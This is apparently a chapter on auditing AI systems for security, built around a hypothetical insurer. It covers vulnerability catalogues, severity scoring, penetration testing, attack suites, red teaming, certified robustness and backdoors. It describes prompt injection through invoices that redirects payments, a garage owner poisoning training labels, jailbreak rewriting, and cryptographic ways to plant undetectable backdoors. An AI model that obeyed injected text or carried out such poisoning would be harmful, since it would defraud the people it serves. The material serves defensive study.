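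The classifier's code multiplies and adds in the same way whether or not the weights contain a backdoor, so reviewing the code won't reveal one. The classifier also has no clear specification. The insurer never defined "severe damage" in code and only has past claims that adjusters graded, so a tester has to ask an adjuster for the right answer to each new photo. Tests for evasion avoid this problem by assuming that a tiny change to a photo should not change its grade. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't help find a backdoor whose trigger is a clearly visible sticker. Kumar and colleagues found that tools already existed for some dynamic tests of models, and left extending them to model stealing, model inversion and membership inference to future research. They described static analysis for such attacks as less explored.

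Reviewers do have better names for what they find. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of types of flaw, whereas CVE lists specific flaws in specific products. Version 4.15 of CWE added an entry for failing to check AI output and marked an older entry, on adversarial inputs, as an AI weakness, according to Cisco, which took part in the work. Prompt injection got its own entry, CWE-1427, after a submission in June 2024, according to the revision history in *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy of the catalogue kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

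CIRCL's *CWE 1427* also warns that a language model often cannot distinguish the malicious part of a prompt from the rest, so naming the weakness doesn't fix it. A reviewer can mark every place where outside text enters a prompt, but the insurer built the assistant to read invoices, so the reviewer would be marking its main function rather than a line of code that someone could correct.

Yang and colleagues use a language model to review code against written criteria instead of fixed patterns. This makes it possible to assess flaws that depend on meaning, such as a tool description written to mislead an agent. The model is vulnerable to the same kind of attack, because the files it reviews may contain instructions, so their software treats those files as untrusted. They keep fixed rules for known software, where a language model would make the results less reproducible.

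### Vulnerability scanning

A scanner identifies the software on a machine and its version, then checks for recorded flaws in that version. This method assumes that somebody has catalogued the product, that version numbers have a clear order, and that each flaw is limited to particular versions.

Yang and colleagues found that AI software often breaks the first two assumptions. Mainstream scanners had few signatures for new products such as the model server Ollama. Some projects use irregular version labels, such as "b7824", "2.3.dev" or "latest". A scanner that expects ordinary version numbers either stops or misinterprets these. Conventional web scanners also look mainly for injection and scripting flaws, while the worst exposures in AI software often come from missing passwords and leaked keys. Tencent reports that its own tool has more than 1,400 rules for over 75 AI components, which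 suggests that scanners now cover some of what they used to miss in AI *software*.

Kumar and colleagues pointed out that an analyst who reads about a new attack on learned models wants to know whether her organisation is affected, but had no way to scan for the answer. This problem is still open. Suppose researchers found a backdoor in the insurer's base model and published a fingerprint of the file. A scanner would recognise an unmodified copy, but the insurer has fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, so the scanner would miss the model even though the backdoor may still work.

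### CVE records

Scanners depend on records of known flaws, and the main public record is CVE. It gives each vulnerability a number, a description and a list of affected products, which works when the flaw is a distinct, fixable defect in a particular product.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most weaknesses of models fail this test. Any model that answers unlimited queries is vulnerable to copying, and any classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples, so a CVE for one model would only restate what is true of the whole class. NVIDIA compares the model to a database under SQL injection, an attack in which a user's text becomes a database command. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application that passed on the text. Likewise, when a model file runs code as it loads, the flaw is in the file format or the loading software.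 NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately backdoored models, because their weights are a specific file that users can identify and remove.

The argument is right about what CVE was built for, and the people who run the programme seem to agree. In October 2025, the programme's AI working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves, and presented a draft playbook on when an AI flaw should get a CVE number. But the comparison with databases is weaker than it looks. An application developer can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no equally reliable separation, so the developer who receives the CVE may be unable to remove the cause. NVIDIA also has an interest in who is held responsible, because it supplies AI models and the software that runs them.

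As a result, few CVE records concern AI. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. It classed about 1.05 per cent as traditional flaws in the AI supply chain and 0.52 per cent, or roughly 670 records, as involving attacks on AI itself. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used an automatic classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions among developers on GitHub and the model repository Hugging Face. Fewer than 0.1 per cent had a CVE number, so an auditor who searches only CVE will miss most of what developers discuss. The share of vulnerabilities that go unrecorded can't be inferred from this figure, because many of the discussions may concern the same flaw, or no flaw at all.

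Separate databases for AI vulnerabilities have not filled the gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public entries in the AI Vulnerability Database, an open project. All the entries date from 2022 and 2023 and concern development. The database does not yet cover systems in use.

### CVSS scores

CVSS turns a description of a flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the part of the score that measures how easy a flaw is to exploit is a product of four factors:

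E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV depends on how close the attacker must get, AC on how complex the attack is, PR on the privileges required, and UI on whether a user must act. Each factor has a few fixed values. For example, anyone could email the insurer an invoice with an injected instruction that makes the assistant pay the wrong account. This attack is remote and simple and needs no privileges or user action, so the standard values give an E of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. A serious loss of integrity adds 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6, and the total rounds up to 7.5, which is rated "high".

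CVSS 3.1 has no entry for a success rate. If the injection works only once in every 200 attempts, the assessor can only change the complexity from low to high, which lowers the score to 5.9, or "medium". An injection that worked once in three attempts, or once in 10,000, would get one of the same two scores. GCVE's *CWE 1427* includes a record of a prompt injection in the software platform GitLab, which gives the complexity as high.

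*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) describes a study in which three language models, with human checks, scored 56 attacks under CVSS and three other schemes. The scores hardly varied between types of attack, so they give an organisation little help in deciding, for example, whether to address jailbreaks or model theft first.

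Work from 2026 suggests that CVSS scores can also be too low for some of these flaws. *SkillVetBench* (2026) covers "skills", which are packages that add abilities to an AI agent. Under CVSS 4.0, skills with prompt injection averaged 3.57, those with supply-chain problems 2.30 and those that exposed data 1.84, all in the "low" band. The benchmark's own judge, a language model, still classified the supply-chain and data-exposure skills as suspicious, because the danger lay in their instructions and in what they downloaded while running. This disagreement alone doesn't prove that the judge's classifications are correct. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, by contrast, finds high severity among recorded flaws that involve a language model's output. Both findings may hold, since people are more likely to apply for a CVE number when a flaw allows code execution.

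Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, try to make CVSS work for LLM-based systems by scoring whole attack paths instead of single flaws. They apply this to a hypothetical healthcare assistant. For each step of an attack, they find a similar published CVE and use its exploitability values. They use the easiest step's score when the attacker can choose between steps, and the hardest step's score when the attacker needs several. They count the harm once, at the attacker's final goal.

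This makes it easy to see which step a defence should block, but the scores are less reliable than they appear. Where no CVE matches, Nagaraja and Bahsi base the score on an analogy, which they document but cannot check against a known answer. Because the hardest step sets the score for the whole path, a path with five difficult steps also scores the same as a path with one. This would overstate the risk in the case of the garage owner, who has to get both his stickers and his false labels into the training set.

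OWASP is building a separate score for AI agents, called AIVSS. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) applies version 0.5 to a protocol that lets agents make payments. The formula takes the average of the CVSS score and a second score for how far the agent's abilities amplify the flaw, then adjusts for how mature the threat is and what defences exist:

AIVSS = (CVSS + amplification) / 2 × maturity × mitigation

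The assessors used 0.97 for maturity, because they had working demonstrations but no attacks on live systems, and 1.0 for mitigation. Averaging can give a serious flaw a much lower score than CVSS does. In one of their cases a CVSS score of 8.9 became an AIVSS score of 6.3, and with these settings a flaw that scored 10 on CVSS but had no amplification would score below 5. An organisation that ranked its ordinary flaws and its agent flaws together by AIVSS score could therefore leave a serious ordinary flaw, such as an open server, to be fixed last. The scheme is still changing. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates that version to March, and OWASP calls the framework a living document. Kumar and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to score vulnerabilities in machine learning, and six years later none of the several available methods has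 become settled practice.

### Penetration testing when nobody breaks in

A penetration tester usually proves a break-in with a result others can reproduce, such as gaining administrator rights or obtaining a restricted file. The method assumes that an attacker does harm by gaining control of a resource. It would reveal a weak password on the insurer's model repository or a way from the claims app into the customer database. But testers have no agreed measure of success for an attack in which the text of an invoice leads the assistant to pay a stranger, because the assistant uses its own valid credentials and the attacker never enters the system.

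Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a new measure of penetration. The organisation first writes down its operational objectives, the outcomes that the system must preserve even under attack. An attacker penetrates the system if he can make the AI violate one of these objectives using only the access that the threat model gives him. Breaking into a server remains one way to do this. An error that no attacker caused doesn't count, however bad it is.

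The insurer might adopt the objective that the assistant pays only the policyholder or the garage he named. If an injected invoice sends £1,800 elsewhere, the tester has confirmed a penetration, and the insurer can't dismiss it as a strange answer from a chatbot. If glare on a wet bonnet makes the classifier grade a scratch as severe, that is a model failure, and it goes to the people responsible for the model's quality. So far the definition works well. A good conventional tester would probably also have reported the misdirected payment, but only if somebody had thought to include invoices in the scope.

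The garage owner's slow attack is a harder case. His hidden text first makes the assistant record the wrong grade in a closed claim, which affects no payment. Allahbakhsh and colleagues call this "behavioral susceptibility", meaning that an attacker changed the system's behaviour without violating a stated objective. They suggest monitoring the model, testing it further or reducing its authority. A busy insurer might well put the finding aside, as it would after a conventional review. The finding would count as a penetration only if the insurer had also written an objective such as "no outsider's document may set a training label", but the insurer would think of that objective only if it had already found the attack.

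Theft fits the definition even less well. A competitor who copies the classifier through ordinary queries gets a correct grade every time, so no single answer is a violation. A thief who reads the weights from a stolen tablet doesn't need the model to behave in any particular way. Allahbakhsh and colleagues regard conventional penetration as a special case of their definition, but as worded it covers only failures that the AI's behaviour causes or contributes to. The insurer would do better to keep both measures of success and count any finding that meets either one.

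They also ask testers to report how many times they tried an attack and how often it worked, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Testers usually need to demonstrate a conventional exploit only once, because it either gives access to the server or doesn't. With a model, one success may be luck, and a run of failures is even harder to interpret.

### What 300 clean trials prove

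Suppose the insurer buys a filter that should block invoices with hidden instructions. A tester submits 300 hostile invoices, and the filter blocks all of them. If the trials are independent and each has the same chance p of getting through, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

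(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The failure rate is therefore probably below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit.

A filter can be bad even if its failure rate is under the 1 per cent limit. A filter that fails 0.5 per cent of the time passes all 300 tests with probability 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent. If attackers then send 10,000 such invoices, about 50 get through. An attacker who keeps sending them has an even chance of at least one success after about 139 invoices.

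| Trials, all blocked | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that a filter with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 22% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Test attacks are often not independent, because testers write a few and reword them to produce the rest. If the 300 invoices are variations on ten ideas, and the filter treats all variations of an idea alike, the test has only ten independent trials and the upper limit is about 26 per cent.

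The larger problem, which the carmaker also had with its road signs, is that the limit applies only to the mixture of invoices the tester chose, and an attacker can send different ones. Suppose the filter never catches instructions printed in mirror writing, and none of the 300 invoices used any. The failure rate on the tester's mixture could be zero, while an attacker who discovers the trick succeeds every time. An attacker can also learn from each rejection, change the next invoice accordingly, and reuse or sell whatever works. The calculation applies to an attacker who picks at random from the tester's collection, and even an unskilled attacker can do better than that by paying attention to the results.

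Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore describe the best possible result as "no observed penetration" under the tested threat model. An honest report on the filter would include the number of trials (300), the number of distinct ideas behind them, the filter's version, and how much the tester knew about the filter.

### Patching, logging and incident response

Patching requires that the developer can change the faulty part without altering the rest, and can send the correction to everyone who has the product. This often works for the software around a model, even when the attack arrives in a prompt. In Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents, a crafted prompt could bypass the step at which a person approves the agent's code. The record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists an upgrade to version 0.8.5 as the remedy, and the developers did not have to make any language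 model resist such prompts.

If the fault is in the weights, the usual repair is to retrain. The insurer would have to work out which closed claims were poisoned, remove them and train again. The new classifier could then differ from the old one on photos that had nothing to do with the attack. Kumar and colleagues saw no clear way to check that a repaired model performs as well as before and no longer has the weakness. Attacks often transfer between models, so a retrained classifier can have the same weakness. Microsoft dealt with the poisoning of its chatbot Tay by switching it off. The insurer could switch off the classifier on its server, but not on a tablet that has no signal. Many organisations would put a filter in front of the model instead, but the model would still have the weakness.

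Logging relies on attacks producing events that look different from normal use, such as a failed login or an unfamiliar program. But a poisoned photo is logged as an ordinary claim, and an injected payment is logged as a payment by the assistant. Kumar and colleagues recommend that developers run the attacks they fear most against their own system and check whether each one can be traced in the logs. For the insurer, this would mean recording the text the assistant read, its tool calls, its changes to memory, and the source of every training label. None of this would improve a CVSS score, so an insurer that chose its defences by score alone would never pay for it. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave their exploitability scores unchanged when a defender adds logs and alerts, because these do not make an attack harder to carry out, although they accept that faster detection limits the damage.

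Incident responders find out how far an attack has spread, then isolate the affected machines. With ransomware, they look for other computers that had contact with the infected one. With a poisoned classifier that grades insurance claims, they need to know which claims it graded, which payments relied on those grades, and whether anybody has trained another model on its output. Taking the classifier offline also stops every claim that depends on it. Kumar and colleagues could not say whether responders should collect the model file, the queries, the training data, the hardware, or all of them. Allahbakhsh and colleagues now give testers a list that includes the model version, its configuration, the prompts, the retrieved documents and the records of tool calls. Responders could use the same list if the insurer had kept the material. For a poisoning attack, they would also need a copy of the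 training set from each quarter.

### Ordinary flaws in AI systems

Defenders of the conventional audit can reply that many serious flaws in AI systems are ordinary ones. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), a study of systems built on neural networks, recommended existing methods for classical vulnerabilities and new countermeasures only for attacks specific to AI. In more recent work, about two-thirds of the AI-related CVEs that Maugeri's system identified were traditional supply-chain flaws, and *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* reaches a similar conclusion about software built around language models.

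These counts are biased because CVE records the kinds of flaw it was designed for and leaves out most weaknesses of models. They show that ordinary flaws are common, but not what share of the total risk those flaws account for. An attacker who finds an open server doesn't need to compute a sticker that fools the model. For an insurer that has never had either kind of assessment, the conventional audit is probably the better place to start, since it is cheaper and its findings usually come with a known fix.

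Conventional controls can also limit attacks that exploit the model. If the payment system refuses any account that the policyholder has not registered, an attacker cannot use the wording of an invoice to send money elsewhere. An auditor can verify that rule by reading the code and trying a few payments, without running 300 trials or understanding how language models work. The rule does not prevent an overpayment when the classifier grades a scratch as severe, because that money goes to a registered account.

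## Controlled tests of models: what they find and what they can prove

A tester has to examine the insurer's classifier itself to find out how easily somebody could make it grade a scratch as severe. The table lists the main methods for testing learned models and the strongest conclusion that a good result from each can support.

| Method | What the tester needs | What she measures | Claim a good result supports |
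|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness test | Labelled inputs, an attack program, a limit on the change | Share of inputs the model still gets right under attack | This attack rarely works within this limit |
| Membership inference test | Training records and similar records from outside the training set | Share of training records the attack identifies at a fixed rate of false alarms | This attack reveals little about most records |
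| Provenance check | Model files, the publisher's fingerprints, records of data sources | Mismatches and blocked files | The files are the published ones, and loading them runs no hidden code |
| Automated attack suite | Access to the running system, a library of attacks | Attack success rate | The system resists most attacks in the library |
| Red teaming by people | Skilled people, a brief, access, time | Ways of causing harm, and the effort each took | This team found nothing serious with this effort |

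### Tests for evasion and for leaked records

A robustness test might start with 1,000 photos that the insurer's classifier grades correctly. The tester sets a limit on how far any pixel may change and runs an attack that searches within that limit for a change that makes the classifier grade the photo wrongly. One common attack, projected gradient descent, applies the fast gradient sign method in many small steps and brings the photo back within the limit after each one. If the classifier still grades 620 photos correctly, its robust accuracy under this attack is 62 per cent.

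The true figure may be lower. The tester has a working adversarial example for each of the other 380 photos, which anyone can check, but for the 620 she knows only that her attack found none. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that testers can usually claim no more than this for a defence supported only by experiments, and that stronger attacks later broke many such defences.

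Free libraries such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Foolbox supply ready-made attacks, so the test takes little effort to run. Choosing the limit takes more thought. A small limit suits an attacker who has to hide the change from people, but the garage owner can put a visible sticker on a car without anyone objecting.

To test for membership inference, the insurer takes 1,000 claims from the training set and 1,000 that the classifier has never seen. The tester runs the simple loss-threshold attack and sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags 5 per cent of the unseen records. If it then flags about 5 per cent of the training records, it does no better than chance. A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), summarises the attack's performance across all thresholds, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

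Both measures can miss a serious leak. If the attack recognises ten of the 1,000 training records with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, its AUC is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.505. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it identifies about 6 per cent of the training records. Both results look harmless, although the attack exposes ten customers with certainty. To detect the leak, the tester would have to measure at a much lower false-alarm rate, which requires far more unseen records.

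### Provenance checks and what a bill of materials leaves out

Provenance checks establish where a model and its data came from. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte of a file. The insurer can compute the hash of its downloaded base model and compare it with the one the publisher posted. It can also set its loader to reject formats that can carry code, such as pickle, and accept safer ones, such as safetensors.

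*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three attempts at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory to build an audit record for models. The first was a detailed AI bill of materials with ten categories of information. Filling it in by hand took too much work, and many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify. The team then tried it on Meta's Llama 3.3 models and the laboratory's own AI platform. They concluded that a list of components does not show how those components interact to create a weakness.

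In the third attempt, software ran the checks and recorded the evidence in 41 fields. The team demonstrated the software on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model. The software blocked both attack files the team had prepared, one in an unsafe format and one with a single altered byte. This shows that the checks work as designed, but two files are too few to estimate how often the checks would fail.

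A matching hash proves only that the insurer has the file the publisher released. If the publisher planted a backdoor before release, the hash will still match. The software therefore also runs the model and compares the probabilities it gives to suspect and clean text, which can reveal contaminated training data. Nathanson and colleagues report the results with the same measures as a membership inference test. They treat the results as a reason to investigate further, not as certification.

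Neither of the two standard formats they examined has a proper place for this evidence. In October 2025, SPDX 3.0 could record a model's identity and benchmark results, while CycloneDX 1.6 had little in common with the 41 fields. A supplier could therefore give the insurer a complete bill of materials for a model that nobody had tested for backdoors.

### Attack suites and attackers who adapt

An automated attack suite runs many known attacks and counts the successes. Yang and colleagues describe Tencent's tool, which includes a test for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The test takes forbidden requests from sixteen datasets and rewrites them with more than 26 techniques. A second language model judges whether each reply is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful reply.

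If the judge wrongly labels 2 per cent of harmless replies as harmful, attacks will appear to succeed 2 per cent of the time even against a model that never produces a harmful reply. When testing agents, the tool can avoid this problem with a canary, a made-up string that the tester plants among information the agent should keep secret. If the string appears in a reply, the agent has leaked it, so the tool doesn't need a judge.

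Even with a perfect judge, a fixed set of attacks overstates security for the same reason as the test with 300 invoices. The suite measures the average success of the n attacks on its list:

suite's rate = (1/n) × Σ P(attack aᵢ works)

An attacker who can choose his method and learn from failure cares about the best attack available:

attacker's rate = max over all attacks a of P(a works)

The second figure is never lower than the first and can be far higher. If a filter always blocks 99 techniques and always misses the hundredth, a suite that tries all 100 equally often will report a 1 per cent success rate, while an attacker who uses only the hundredth will succeed 100 per cent of the time. Developers can also adjust a defence until it blocks every technique on the published lists, and a perfect score then shows little more than that the defence blocks those techniques.

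*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises researchers for testing defences on collections of prompts that worked against earlier models. An adaptive attack is a fairer test because the tester knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. In the paper's own tests, stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

A fixed suite is still useful for checking whether a new version of a system is worse than the last. To assess a claim about security, the insurer should ask for an adaptive test, and the tester should report whether she was still finding new attacks when she stopped.

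### Red teaming by people

Human testers can look for attacks that no library contains. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws in an AI system, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. The team receives a brief and some access to the system, tries an attack, changes its approach after each failure and records what worked. The developer can then try to reproduce each finding.

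Majumdar and colleagues report that red teaming has no agreed scope, structure or assessment criteria. A company can advertise a product as "red-teamed" whether its team spent an afternoon typing prompts into a chatbot or a month testing the whole system. They warn that red teaming can become a performance that does little to reduce risk. They also note that most testing is in English and that most AI experts overlook threats from insiders.

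They propose that model-level red teams test the model and system-level red teams examine every stage of the system's life, from the first idea to retirement. In the garage owner's attack, a model-level team might test the damage classifier for weeks without trying his sticker, while a system-level team could find the route from his invoices to the training labels without using any machine learning.

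However, a wider scope does not supply the missing criteria. Majumdar and colleagues want teams to ask what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure under real conditions. This is a good question, but no team can ever finish answering it. Written objectives, which Allahbakhsh and colleagues ask for in penetration tests, would help because the team would at least know what counts as success.

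### How many poisoned documents are enough

A red team is unlikely to find a backdoor by guessing its trigger, so it matters how easily an attacker could plant one. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the training data. For a large language model, even 0.1 per cent is an enormous amount of text, so the attack looked impractical.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half the runs used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, and the rest, all with the two smaller sizes, used half or double that. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each contained the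 start of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text looks random. They compared each model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

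In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

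The experiments were limited to simple backdoors, and the study did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that developers normally add later. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers struggle less with the number of documents than with getting any chosen document into the training set, because an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

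A percentage is therefore a poor safety threshold for auditors. A rule that allowed suspicious text to make up 0.1 per cent of the largest training set would permit about 155,000 documents of the size used in the experiment, about 600 times as many as the attack needed.

Reading a random sample does not help much either. If the same training set consisted of 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, a reviewer would have to read about 3.1 million of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 250. She would also have to recognise it, which is easy with gibberish but could be hard with a subtler attack.

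Auditors can do more by examining who can add data, how much any one source contributes and whether the developer has kept a copy of each training set. The insurer could count how many closed claims came from each garage. Souly and colleagues did not test image classifiers, so their results do not show how many stickered scratches the garage owner needs. But the insurer should not assume a larger archive of honest claims would protect it.

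### What a proof looks like

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every sufficiently small change to an input, including changes that no tester has tried. Cohen and colleagues start with any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To grade a photo, a computer makes many copies, adds random noise to the pixels of each one and asks f to grade them all. The smoothed classifier returns the most common grade. This grade stays the same for every change to the photo that is smaller than the radius

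R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.
- pA is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common grade.
- pB is the probability that f gives it the second most common grade.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28.

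The size of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The proof works because a small change to the photo only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies. The old and new distributions overlap so much that the leading grade stays ahead, whatever grades f assigns to individual copies.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. In an image with brightness levels from 0 to 255, an attacker could change one pixel by about 163 levels, or 100 pixels by about 16 levels each, without changing the grade.

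Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it from a sample. Suppose she notes the leading grade and then draws 300 new noisy copies, all of which get that grade. Then pA is at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence, by the same calculation as for the 300 blocked invoices, and the radius is about 1.16. The sample supports a much stronger claim here than it did for the filter, because the computer draws the noise, which makes the trials independent, and because the theorem extends the result from random noise to deliberate attacks.

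Obtaining the guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer at a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of images, with 67 per cent accuracy when there was no attack. At a radius of 3, these figures fell to 12 and 44 per cent. The insurer would also have to use the smoothed classifier for real claims, because the guarantee does not apply to f alone.

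The guarantee does not cover changes larger than R. A sticker that covers 30 by 30 pixels and changes each by 100 levels has an ℓ2 norm of about 12. A change in camera angle or lighting can alter almost every pixel. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, because the usual symmetric noise protects only a ball around the input.

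The guarantee also covers only the stability of a grade, not its correctness. If the garage owner's sticker is already in the photo and the poisoned classifier grades the scratch as severe, the insurer may get a certificate for the wrong grade. The guarantee does not cover membership inference, model stealing or prompt injection.

### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The dishonest firm wants to be able to change any decision later by slightly altering the application.

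Their first construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. The dishonest firm adds a signature checker to the model that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its possible signature. A valid signature changes the decision. The signature can be hidden in minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

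Without the secret key, nobody can find an application on which the backdoored model differs from the original in a feasible amount of computing time. This holds for every training method and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. However, an auditor who can read the model's weights and structure might notice the signature checker.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer:

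h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and then learns only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest firm does the same, but draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers consider hard enough to base encryption on.

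This second result assumes that the trainer is dishonest, that the auditor has realistic computing power and that those lattice problems are hard to solve. The proof does not cover deep networks of the kind the insurer uses, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern would survive further training. They do show that the signature backdoor can survive it, by describing how to build a network that gradient descent does not change. The insurer would probably notice such a network, because training it on the insurer's claims would have no effect.

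The theorem is consistent with the smoothing guarantee, which assumes nothing about the original classifier, so smoothing a backdoored model also blocks the backdoor for changes within the radius. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a dishonest trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Their result also implies that even a model produced by a perfectly robust training method could have a backdoored counterpart in which every input has an adversarial example close to it. No efficient test could distinguish the two models.

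An attacker who can only poison data has less power than a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. The attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn, and if training can teach the model the rule, a defender can learn it too by repeating the training with as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from a defender with such examples.

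This would help the insurer only after it had caught the garage owner. It could then use photos of stickered scratches to learn the trigger and search its other claims for it. Kaneko's proof is about recovering a trigger rule from examples, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

When the trainer is untrusted, the insurer can check the training instead of the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers and require a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. This takes much more computing than ordinary training and does not help a customer who relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the procedure. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove or weaken a backdoor without detecting it. Whether this works depends on the mathematical properties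 of the correct answers.

### FRAME: ranking attacks by risk

No organisation can run every test on every system. In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) propose a method for ranking attacks by risk. They argue that libraries such as ART measure how well an attack works on a model in isolation, but not whether a particular attacker could carry it out.

Someone who knows the system first fills in a questionnaire about it and about one chosen attacker. The answers become scores between 0 and 1, such as one for how easily the attacker can alter training data. For each attack, FRAME multiplies the scores for everything the attack requires, separately for its digital and physical versions. It then takes logarithms and rescales the results from 0 to 1 to get each version's feasibility.

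FRAME next estimates a success rate from published attacks on similar systems. Multiplying this rate by the feasibility gives a likelihood L for each version. The final score combines both likelihoods with the impact I:

S = 10 × I × [1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical)]

Suppose the policyholder can edit a photo or put a patterned film on the car door. With invented likelihoods of 0.3 for the edited photo and 0.4 for the film, the combined likelihood is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.58. If the impact is 0.7, the risk score is about 4.1 out of 10.

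The rescaling makes this score relative. The most feasible attack on the list always gets a feasibility of 1, even if it is very difficult. FRAME is therefore better suited to ranking attacks on one system than to comparing two systems. The published formula for impact also appears to contain an error, because it gives a lower value for more severe harm, contrary to the accompanying text.

Shapira and colleagues also update a score after adversarial retraining (training the model on adversarial examples) by multiplying the old score by the attack's success rate after retraining. This exaggerates the benefit of the defence, because the old score already includes the original success rate. If retraining cuts that rate from 60 to 30 per cent, the likelihood should halve, but their formula reduces the score by 70 per cent.

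The evaluation of FRAME covered six real systems, including a malware classifier for email and a scheduler for satellite beams. People who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire, looked at the highest-ranked attacks and said whether they agreed. Three experts then discussed the results and rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. They gave the individual top-ranked attacks average scores of 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance.

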